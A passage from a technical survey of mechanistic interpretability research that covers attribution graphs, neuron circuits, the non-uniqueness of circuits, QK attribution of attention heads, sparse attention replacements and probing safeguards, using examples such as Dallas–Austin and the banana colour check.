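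Another edge runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps and uses a shortcut at the same time. Someone who asked only whether the model reasons or remembers would miss this combination.

The graph describes the rebuilt computation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They inhibited each group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

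They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the California features. When they inhibited the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

The Sacramento result matches one of the earlier predictions for this example, but an experimenter could get it from block outputs alone, as Gurnee and colleagues later did with spiders and ants. The inhibition results show that the model determines the state and the kind of answer through largely separate features, which swapping the middle term wouldn't reveal. Neither experiment measures how much the shortcut contributes in an ordinary run.

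Some of the agreement between the graph and the model is also automatic, because the intervention holds activations at their changed values up to a chosen layer, and direct effects before that layer must therefore match the graph. For this reason, Lindsey and colleagues treat changes in the model's output as the most important validation. They also fixed their feature groups before measuring any effects, so they could not regroup the features to fit the results.

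### How much of the model the graphs capture

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes. They say that even in those examples, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model does.

One reason to trace the components inside each block is that the transcoder reproduces the MLPs imperfectly. If it replaces them without error nodes to correct it, its mistakes compound from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested this on a small 18-layer model, using prompts for which the model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. The most likely next token stayed the same on half of these prompts. The average reconstruction error was about 11.5 per cent for that model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5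 Haiku, so the error nodes hold a substantial part of what the MLPs compute.

Ameisen and colleagues also measure how much of a graph's influence on the output they can trace back to the prompt. In one example graph they could trace 61 per cent, and the rest ended at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. With transcoders trained separately for each layer, they could trace only 37 per cent on the same prompt. When the model refused an obfuscated request for malware, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

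To test how well the edges predict what happens in the real model, Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effect on later features with the influence the graph assigned, finding a rank correlation of 0.72. In a broader comparison, disturbances had reasonably similar effects in the rebuilt and original models one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. This matters for multi-step reasoning because a chain of several steps usually spans many layers.

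A cross-layer transcoder can also make a chain of steps look shorter than it is in the model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from per-layer transcoders contained a path through seven consecutive Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed them into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but a feature that writes to many layers at once is not a component of the original model. That is a serious drawback if the aim is to identify which components carried out the computation.

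The features cause two further problems. The graphs show only active features, so they leave out any step that works by keeping a feature inactive. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all twelve. Grouping features into supernodes by hand fixes this, but makes the result depend more on human judgement.

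### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons instead of using a transcoder. Many researchers had assumed this would produce very large circuits, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Arora and colleagues think earlier comparisons measured MLPs in the wrong place.

An MLP's last step is its output projection, the matrix that maps neuron activations back to the residual stream. Before the projection, each neuron's activation is a single number, which an experimenter can remove without changing the other neurons' activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the projection multiplies this number by the neuron's output vector, which has 4,096 coordinates, and adds the result to the contributions of 14,335 other neurons. Removing the neuron's effect after this step would require adjusting nearly every coordinate. Ablating a single coordinate would not isolate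 the neuron either, because it would disturb nearly every neuron's contribution.

The nonlinear function in an MLP also acts on each neuron separately, which favours aligning useful properties with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable favours the coordinates after the projection. Arora and colleagues suggest this is why, in their tests of subject–verb agreement, circuits made of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. The model had to prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", for example, or "like" to "likes" after "The athlete that the managers".

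Sparse autoencoder features still gave slightly smaller circuits than neurons when the researchers scored each neuron's importance with integrated gradients. This standard method averages the gradient at several points between two inputs, and it needed ten backward passes in their setup. The researchers then switched to RelP, which uses a single backward pass and treats the nonlinear operations as fixed multipliers. With RelP, about 200 neurons reached nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and sparse autoencoder features no longer gave smaller circuits. RelP freezes attention patterns only to compute the scores, and the researchers ran the final tests on the unmodified model.

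The comparison is limited because it tested subject-verb agreement, not multi-step reasoning, and its learned features came from sparse autoencoders rather than the cross-layer transcoders used for the Dallas graph. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but they had kept only the neurons with the highest activations. Arora and colleagues object that this doesn't test neurons chosen by attribution.

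To test something closer to reasoning, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals and traced Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Dallas question. The method returned 257 neurons, from which they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Scaling a group's activations up or down changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing "Texas" made the model name other capitals.

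Intervening on a single neuron in block 23 changed the answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This suggests that the neuron helps the model get from a state to its capital, which is a more specific claim than a probe for "Texas" could support.

The match with Anthropic's graph is striking because the model and the units are both different. But the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, already knowing which groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, which weakens the evidence. The labels are also approximate. They come from existing automatic descriptions, and one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston.

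Unlike the 2025 graphs, neuron circuits need no error nodes, because they use the model's own neurons and so have no reconstruction error. They also need no transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train. A circuit of 257 neurons is still too large to read comfortably, but Arora and colleagues report that a follow-up system, ADAG, largely automates the grouping and labelling.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

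All this assumes there is one circuit to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The search found 85 circuits inside it that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, a circuit could be validly interpreted as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways.

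XOR can be computed, for example, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". Both give the same answers through different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that matched their steps. For both algorithms, changing the matched neurons changed the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. An explanation mainly has to name the steps and predict the effects of intervening on them, and two incompatible accounts can each do this.

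Larger networks had more explanations. The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell as a single network learned more logic gates at once, up to about four. Language models learn a vast number of tasks, so the problem could be milder for them, but the experiments don't establish this.

Chen and colleagues found the same problem in GPT-2. They searched for a circuit for indirect object identification, then searched again with a penalty for reusing any of its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Each circuit scored 100 per cent when all edges outside it were set to zero. They also found a circuit of three edges, and could still find other good circuits after removing any one of those edges.

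With the first circuit removed, the rest of the model scored 46 per cent, although it still contained over 90 per cent of the second circuit's edges. Either the other edges interfere with the second circuit, or the few edges the two circuits share matter a great deal. If the other edges interfere, a search over 32,000 switches may be able to assemble a subgraph that works in isolation but isn't what the intact model relies on. Chen and colleagues instead think the different circuits are mechanisms that coexist in normal operation. They say their results invalidate the claim that circuit discovery finds *the* mechanism, but not circuit discovery itself.

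The circuit found also depends on the method used. Mahale ran circuit discovery on the same task under thousands of combinations of published settings, varying the search method, the ablation, the metric and other choices. Across the 7,561 runs that produced a circuit, the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 per cent. About 48 per cent of the circuits lay mainly in GPT-2's early layers and 44 per cent mainly in its late ones. Still, among circuits of equal size, the resulting descriptions were more consistent than those of random circuits. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits can also change substantially when researchers swap the examples that define a behaviour for equivalent ones, and proposes a method with stability guarantees.

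*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for chained facts. Yavuz asked three small models (those in the full study have 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters) questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The bridge entity is Simba, and the answer is Scar. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the model prefer the bridge entity in 28 of 32 cases across the three models, while doing the same with random neurons never did.

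Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the model's preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model only slightly preferred the right answer, and in 4 of the 13 where its preference was strong, though he chose the line between slight and strong after seeing some of the data.

This pattern suggests that non-uniqueness need not imply separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects mostly added up, so when the model was close to switching answers, any of several subsets contributing to the same total could be enough to change its output.

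### Replies to the objection

Méloux and colleagues consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. This is reasonable for controlling a model, but less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the model derived "Austin" from "Texas", because if two accounts disagree about that, one must be wrong.

Defenders can also argue that circuits with different parts may carry out the same computation. Mahale cites an experiment in which Bayat Makou and colleagues found such circuits when they varied the inputs but kept the task fixed. He doubts that this explains his own results, because his circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where 1 is full agreement). But a third of his circuits had only ten edges, and the smallest circuits disagreed most, so some may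 have been too small to do the task well.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats non-uniqueness as a drawback that must be accepted in order to compare explanations. Under this approach, an interpretation only makes sense relative to a chosen set of variables, such as "city", "state" and "capital". One interpretation can then have many implementations, and one circuit can have different interpretations at different levels of detail.

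Stricter tests could rule out some rival explanations. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for every internal state, including those in the parts of the model it leaves out, and checking it against several criteria at once. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, since one extra node is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

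In a separate experiment on capital cities, Yavuz found that the model needed 12 selected neurons even though they carried nothing specific to the country asked about. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. By the usual standard, that is enough to conclude that the neurons help recall the capital. A better control was to give the same neurons their values from questions about other countries. This changed nothing, as their activations were nearly constant across questions.

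The Dallas result holds up fairly well against these objections if the claim is only that the models use an intermediate Texas step. Two teams, studying different models and different units, each found this step, and changing it altered the answer as expected. Neither result shows that a particular set of features or neurons is the only one that could fill that role.

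## The case that attention patterns need their own explanation

Anthropic's attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so they don't explain why a head attended to one token and not another. For example, when a prompt asks in what year World War II ended, offers the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and ends with "Answer: (", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "B". The original graph for this prompt has an edge from "B" features at the option's label to the output "B". This edge is correct, but it doesn't explain how the model picked B. If the model had picked C, the graph would presumably have had the same edge with "C" in place of "B".

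The team that built the graphs has acknowledged this. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write that the missing information is the crux of the computation for many prompts, and that graphs without it are useless for those prompts. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call this gap the core remaining problem in understanding attention. Many researchers still work around it. The graphs in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) also freeze attention, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) says that such graphs do not explain attention routing.

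Researchers who want a separate explanation of attention patterns can accept most of the other two positions. They argue that several tokens in a prompt usually carry usable information, and that the answer depends on which of them a head attends to. This matters for multi-step reasoning whenever a step consists of finding the right item in the prompt or comparing two items.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

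Before the softmax, a head's score depends on just two vectors: the residual stream at the position that attends (the query side, i) and at the position it might attend to (the key side, j). Merging the query and key weights into one matrix M gives

```
M           = W_Q W_Kᵀ / √d
score(i, j) = x_i M x_jᵀ
```

The score is bilinear, which means that it is linear in either vector when the other stays fixed. If each vector is a sum of parts, the score is therefore a sum over pairs of parts. Kamath and colleagues use the features of sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream, plus a constant bias and an error:

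```
x_i         = sum over m of q_m f_m + bias + error_i
x_j         = sum over n of k_n f_n + bias + error_j
score(i, j) = sum over m, n of q_m k_n (f_m M f_nᵀ)
              + terms that involve a bias or an error
```

Here q_m and k_n are the activations of features m and n at the two positions, and f_m and f_n are the features' directions. The number f_m M f_nᵀ depends only on the head and the two features, and measures how strongly the head responds to that pair. The terms add up exactly to the score, and Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown QK attribution.

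An invented example based on the World War II question shows how this works. At the last token, two query features are active: "about to answer a multiple-choice question", with an activation of 2, and "the question asks for a year", with 1. Of the two key features, "correct answer" is active only at 1945, and "a year" is active at all three options, each with an activation of 1. The head responds to the four query-key pairs with strengths of 1.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, in the order of the rows below.

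| Query feature × key feature | A: 1776 | B: 1945 | C: 1865 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice × correct answer | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Multiple choice × a year | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Asks for a year × correct answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Asks for a year × a year | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Score | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.9 |
| Attention weight after softmax | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.04 |

The largest term suggests that the head attends to the option marked as correct when the model has to choose one. This can be tested by moving the "correct answer" feature from 1945 to 1865, which should give option C the weight of 0.92, or by deleting the feature, which should leave each option with a third.

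The example also shows the method's main weakness. The two "a year" terms make up 0.9 of option B's score of 4.0, but they have no effect on the attention pattern, because they raise all three scores equally and the softmax depends only on differences. Someone looking only at the terms for option B would wrongly rank "asks for a year × a year" as the second most important reason. A strongly negative term at option A could also be decisive without appearing in option B's list. Kamath and colleagues compute the terms at every position but have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand.

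Many models also use rotary positional encoding, which rotates each query and key by angles that depend on the token's position. The matrix used to compute the attention score from two tokens' residual stream vectors therefore changes with the distance between the tokens, so the score depends partly on information that isn't in the residual stream.

The error terms, like the error nodes in an attribution graph, have no interpretation. Even without them, the list of terms can be long. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out that a score may depend on a quadratic number of feature pairs. For example, if two tokens each have 100 active features, one head's score for that pair has 10,000 terms.

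### Linking a head to the answer

A head's reason for attending to a token matters only if the model uses what the head copied. Kamath and colleagues therefore also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of an attribution graph. In the original graphs this is very hard, because an edge can span many layers, and the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. They avoid the problem by placing features at every layer, so that each edge crosses a single block. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i, head h has the loading

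```
loading(h) = a_s × a_t × (v_s W_V W_O · v_t) × attention weight of h from i to j
```

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations, v_s and v_t are their directions, and the weight matrices belong to head h. The loadings of all the heads add up to the part of the edge that runs through attention. The rest runs through the MLP or straight along the residual stream. This has a cost, since the contributions through MLPs are no longer linear as they were with transcoders, and may apply only to the prompt at hand.

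Head loadings identify which heads to examine, and QK attribution then helps explain why those heads attended where they did. In the World War II prompt, a fairly small group of heads carried the edges from option B. Because of a query-side bias, these heads tend by default to attend to tokens with "correct answer" features, and the tendency is stronger when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on the key side of option B and injected them into option A or C. The model's answer changed with the steering, and they consider the mechanism validated.

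To answer the question, the model has to identify the right option and find its letter. QK attribution explains the second step much better than the first. The "correct answer" features seem to come from features for 1945 as the end of the war, combined with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. But error nodes hide the inputs that come from other tokens, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model identified 1945 as correct.

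The researchers ran a more selective test on the "Aunt Sally" example of induction. The relevant heads combined two heuristics, attending to any name and attending to the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers scaled down the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in the input to those heads' QK circuits, leaving them unchanged for the rest of the model. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. Like attention knockout, this test could show that attention to "Sally" matters, but it also identified the property of "Sally" that makes the heads attend to it.

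The change required steering roughly 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect a form of self-repair, in which later heads start attending to "Sally" when earlier ones stop. When they froze the patterns of all the heads they weren't steering, they could get the same effect by steering fewer than half as many.

A single head can also attend to the same token for several independent reasons. When the name was "Aunt Mary Sue" and the prompt ended in "Aunt Mary", the heads matched "Mary" with "the token after Mary", and separately matched names of aunts and uncles with each other. The cross terms between these two pairs were weak. A one-line label for such a head would miss at least one of the reasons.

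QK attribution also helped explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes *Le contraire de "petit" est "* (French for *The opposite of "small" is "*) with "grand". The original graph showed "small" features turning into "large" features, but not how. Kamath and colleagues found a limited set of heads that make this change. When they inhibited the "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Inhibiting "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The word "contraire" therefore matters partly because it determines where these heads attend.

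### Checking an answer without first computing it

The strongest evidence for studying attention separately comes from asking Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answers "Yes", or "No" if the colour is changed to red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first recalls that bananas are yellow. They had expected it to do so and then compare this with the colour in the question.

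They traced "Yes" back to a "plausible properties of things" feature and "No" back to a "discordant statements" feature. Both received strong input from features at "banana", many of which were generic, such as one for nouns that follow a description. The features differed somewhat between the two prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite results. The prompts differed clearly in which attention heads carried the information.

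Concordance heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and discordance heads do so when they don't. QK attribution shows that the pair "yellow" and "banana" raises the concordance heads' score and lowers that of the discordance heads, while the pair "red" and "banana" has the reverse effect. Once they attend, the concordance heads' OV circuits write "plausible property" into the residual stream, and those of the discordance heads write "discordant statement". The comparison therefore takes place in the QK circuits, and the OV circuits only write its result.

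To test this, the researchers took the "yellow" prompt and changed only the query-side input to these heads, reducing one "yellow" feature and adding one "red" feature. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling up the output of a single head also reversed the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took a stronger intervention than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues tentatively suggest that an answer may have to pass several checks to count as correct, while one clear mismatch is enough to reject it.

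The same heads behaved similarly with "18+5=23?", which the model accepts, and "18+6=23?", which it rejects. At "23", the query side had features for numbers 5 apart, and the key side had features for the second number in the sum. When that number was 5, these features together raised the concordance heads' score, and when it was 6, they raised the discordance heads' score. The model seems to have checked a property that the right answer must have. Here too, the researchers saw no clear sign that it first worked out the sum and then compared it with 23.

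A probe that detected "23" at the end of the first sum would be misleading, since the number is already in the prompt. Someone who failed to find the computed sum in the block outputs might conclude that the model was guessing, when it was checking the sum in another way.

However, the evidence covers only two kinds of question in one model. For the sums, Kamath and colleagues report the attention patterns and QK attributions but no intervention. The autoencoders also don't capture everything, so failing to find a trace of the recall step is only weak evidence that the step didn't happen. The eigenvalues of the combined query–key matrix provide evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoders. They indicate whether a head favours similar or dissimilar vectors, and they skew positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads.

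### The same heads on ordinary text

An attention head that picks the right option in a multiple-choice question may do something quite different in other text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) present a tool for studying heads across a wide range of text. They used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, first looking at where a head attends in many passages and then running QK attribution on individual pairs of tokens.

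Some heads were easy to describe. In one poem, a head attended from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hadn't appeared before. The query-side feature represented an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key-side feature represented a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, which made the model more likely to end the line. Its OV circuit does the same job as an ordinary induction head's, but its QK circuit matches rhymes instead of identical words. Luger and colleagues found similar heads that match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle".

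Another head reverses a relationship in the residual stream. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi rather than Modrić, although only Modrić played for Real Madrid. Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of them is foreign. In 98 per cent of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city.

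The head's weights explain this. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 (opposite) to 1 (the same). The researchers subtracted the average across countries or cities from each vector, and then compared countries with cities:

| Vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Country and its own cities, in the residual stream | +0.17 |
| The country's query and its own cities' keys | −0.47 |
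| The country's query and other countries' cities' keys | +0.01 |

Countries and their cities are similar in the residual stream, but the head's query and key weights turn this similarity into dissimilarity, so the head attends more to the foreign city. Someone who knew only about the similarity would probably predict that the head attends to a country's own cities.

Even this head is only partly explained. On ordinary text it sometimes attends between places in the same region, but some of its strongest examples don't involve places. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a". Using QK attribution, Luger and colleagues found a Zambian feature at "a" and traced it to an earlier head that had copied it from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87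 to 0.08. For the other 51 African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The attention pattern alone would have been hard to interpret, because it depended on a feature that an earlier head had added to an unrelated word.

Other heads are hard to summarise for different reasons. One does three jobs. It helps measure the length of a line, links the pieces of a long word, and links the two tokens that make up a year such as 1776. The attention patterns and the attributions both suggested that the third job covers all years from 1000 to 1999, but when the researchers tried each year, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. They had understood the individual examples, but not well enough to predict new ones, as an explanation should.

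The head behind multiple-choice answers is even harder to explain. On ordinary text, it also helps label sentiment and work out which speaker comes next in a dialogue. It seems to match "content marked as relevant" with "about to produce that content", but entirely different features are active in each case. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head does one general job, though they don't have a description precise enough to test against every example. So far they have studied only one pair of tokens at a time, and their method would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which depends on competition between tokens.

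### Replacing attention with simpler heads

The difficulty with such heads has led researchers to look for better units, just as they replaced neurons with transcoder features. Jermyn and colleagues compared learned features that could each use a mixture of heads with features tied to a single head, and found that the first kind reached the same accuracy with half to a quarter as many active. They take this as moderate evidence for attention superposition, in which the model spreads one function over several heads. But the mixed-head features use the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain how those patterns arise.

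*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) introduces Lorsa (low-rank sparse attention), a trained replacement for the whole attention sublayer. For Llama 3.1 8B, it replaces each layer's 32 heads with about 32,000 much simpler ones, of which 128 are active on any token. Each new head reads a single direction at the source token and writes a single direction at the destination, so its OV circuit moves just one number. Lorsa is trained to match the original sublayer's total output.

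To see whether the new heads are easier to understand, the team had a language model describe them and scored the descriptions. In the small model Pythia-160M, the Lorsa heads scored better than sparse autoencoder features in 6 of 24 comparisons and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. The team also found Lorsa versions of known head types, such as induction heads, and estimates that about a quarter of the Lorsa heads correspond to functions spread over several original heads.

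Lorsa also breaks down how Llama 3.1 8B collects the numbers in "36+62=". Three Lorsa heads bring information about the 36 to the last token. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three more heads do the same for 62. The original heads' attention patterns would show that the last token attends to both numbers, but not that it receives each one as a set of overlapping conditions.

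Lorsa simplifies what heads copy much more than where they attend. He et al. had hoped to simplify the QK circuits as well, but performance fell sharply when they reduced the circuits' dimensions. They therefore kept the original 128 dimensions and let groups of 128 Lorsa heads share one QK circuit. Jermyn et al. had a similar problem rebuilding attention patterns from pairs of one-dimensional query and key features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction, and adding more features didn't help. Both results suggest that many QK circuits need several dimensions at once, though poor training could also explain them.

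The replacement has further problems. Luger and colleagues object that a head for copying or counting upwards, which handles many different words in the same way, is split into many separate Lorsa heads. The Lorsa QK circuits also aren't simply copies of the original ones, so explaining where a Lorsa head attends strictly explains only the replacement. In early attempts, He and colleagues failed to find Lorsa heads that work together across layers through their queries or keys, as the two heads in an induction circuit do. A method for explaining multi-step reasoning would need to find such combinations.

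OpenMOSS has since combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, dated February 2026 in its software package *Llamascopium*. These replace both the attention and the MLP sublayers, so attention heads appear in an attribution graph as nodes with their own inputs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* generates such graphs for the small open model Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, it lists the query and key features that contributed most to the head's score, both singly and in pairs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced the tool in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, which includes the Dallas–Austin graph with attention nodes added. Such a graph covers the whole path from "Dallas" to "Austin", but it can contain approximation errors from both kinds of replacement, so it needs at least as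 much testing on the original model as the earlier graphs did.

### Training a model to attend less

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, change the model itself. They add a gate to every attention weight and continue training:

```
gate(i, j) = 1 with probability sigmoid(query_i · key_j), otherwise 0
weight used = gate(i, j) × softmax weight(i, j)
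```

Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss close to a target. A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas an ordinary softmax gives every token some weight. After training, GPT-2 used 0.22 per cent of its attention connections and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, used 0.44 per cent. The loss rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo.

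The sparse models are much easier to trace. When GPT-2 had to copy the next letter of a repeated sequence, explaining 90 per cent of its preference for the right letter took 61 heads in the original and 9 in the sparse version. Draye and colleagues also trained cross-layer transcoders for both versions and examined ten attribution graphs. Accounting for 90 per cent of the attention behind an edge took, on average, 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse model.

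For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. The five heads' keys depended on features for both "opposite" and "large", and their queries depended mainly on features for bracketed words. Draye and colleagues say this agrees with the antonym result in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

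A small model trained on two-digit addition shows how this could help explain multi-step reasoning. The ordinary version spread information about every digit over all positions. The sparse version first attended to the digits it had to add and then, in the next layer, to the carry, but only if there was one. Its attention patterns therefore showed the steps of the calculation in order.

The sparse model performs about as well as the original, but it may have learned another way of solving the task, particularly since training rewards it for using fewer connections. The method therefore shows that a model can do without most of its attention connections, but not whether the original model used them. The transcoder comparison also used only GPT-2, which the researchers had retrained on texts of just 64 tokens, far shorter than most reasoning problems.

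### Tracing the causes of one attention weight

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, avoid both learned replacements and retraining. Their method, ACC++, starts from a single head that attends from one token to another, and looks for the earlier components that made it do so:

1. It splits the residual stream at each of the two tokens into the outputs of all earlier components.
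2. It breaks the head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions, using the singular value decomposition. Each pair has one direction on the query side and one on the key side, and the head compares what lies along them.
3. It treats each combination of a component and a direction as a possible signal.
4. It estimates how much each signal contributes to the attention weight after the softmax, and removes the strongest signals one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold.

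The removed signals explain that weight. The method then repeats the process for the earlier heads that produced them. Because it scores signals after the softmax, a term that raises every token's score equally no longer looks important, unlike the "a year" terms in the invented example. It also includes biases and rotary encoding in the calculation. On indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, its graphs averaged 215 connections, compared with 7,086 for the team's previous method, which used a linear approximation of the softmax.

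ACC++ found that the same attention head in GPT-2 can respond to different signals in different sentences. If a sentence begins "Jack and Kelly went to the garden" and Jack then gives something away, the recipient is Kelly, the second name. Four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a later head attends to her name because of this mark. When the recipient's name comes first, the mark doesn't help identify it, and the later head relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A circuit diagram that listed only components would include this head in both cases but wouldn't show the difference.

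Franco and colleagues had a language model write a description of each signal, then checked whether the description applied to the signal's strongest examples more often than to random text. By that test, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. The share was lowest in the largest model, but three models from different families are too few to establish a trend with size.

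A more serious limit for chained facts is that ACC++ doesn't trace what caused an MLP to send a signal. The team used it on the Dallas prompt, but if an MLP turns "Dallas" into "Texas", the trace stops at that MLP.

### Whether this still relies on block outputs

As the toy example of Ana's and Ben's keys showed, explaining an attention pattern requires describing what the query and key weights do, in addition to the block outputs. This also applies to QK attribution, although people who think block outputs are enough can object that it starts from them, since Kamath and colleagues take both the query and key features from the residual stream.

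In a real model, given "yellow" at one token and "banana" at another, a concordance head attends and a discordance head does not, even though the features at both tokens are the same for either head.

A better version of the objection is that sparse autoencoders learn to reconstruct the residual stream, and the features that do this best may not be the ones a head compares. Jermyn and colleagues trained features to reconstruct the stream, passed them through single heads, and found the results substantially harder to interpret than features trained for attention from the start. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* suggests training autoencoders on the queries and keys instead. ACC++ needs no learned features, but it still begins by splitting up the residual stream, and describing its signals in words brings back much of the same difficulty.

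Some prompts don't need this analysis. Jermyn and colleagues say that a learned attention feature can often be interpreted just by looking at where it attends. The Dallas prompt names only one city, so there is little doubt about which city the model has to read. If the prompt were "Ana moved from Oakland to Dallas. The capital of the state she left is", an explanation of the answer "Sacramento" would have to include how the model selected "Oakland" rather than "Dallas".

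## Whether information that can be read out is actually used

Suppose a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, finds "Texas" in the block output at the word "Dallas". Researchers disagree about whether this counts as finding a reasoning step. The developers of some models that reason in vectors instead of words have treated readable intermediate results as evidence of how those models work. Barez and colleagues don't count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability.

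If the probe finds "Texas", the model may have computed it and then used it, or computed it and never used it. It is also possible that the model did not compute it, and that the probe itself learned which state goes with the word "Dallas".

### Two older safeguards

Researchers introduced control tasks to catch probes that learn the answers themselves instead of reading them from the model. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes these tasks as giving each word a random label and training the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns randomly assigned states for 300 cities as easily as the real ones, its accuracy on the real ones may come mostly from memorisation. Testing the probe on cities it has never seen guards against the same problem.

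Neither check rules out that a probe relies on a related property. Barez and colleagues give the example of word frequency, which correlates with part of speech. A probe for "Texas" could similarly score well by detecting southern cities.

The other safeguard is to remove the direction that the probe found and see whether the model gets worse. If u is that direction, with length 1, and h is the block output, then

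```
h′ = h − (h · u) u
```

Once direction u is removed, the probe can no longer read anything along it. If the model's accuracy then drops, and drops less when a random direction is removed instead, the model probably used the information along u. Elazar and colleagues used this approach to separate information that is merely present from information that affects predictions. It is a better test than probing alone, but even if accuracy doesn't drop, the model may still use the same information along other directions or may have used it in an earlier block.

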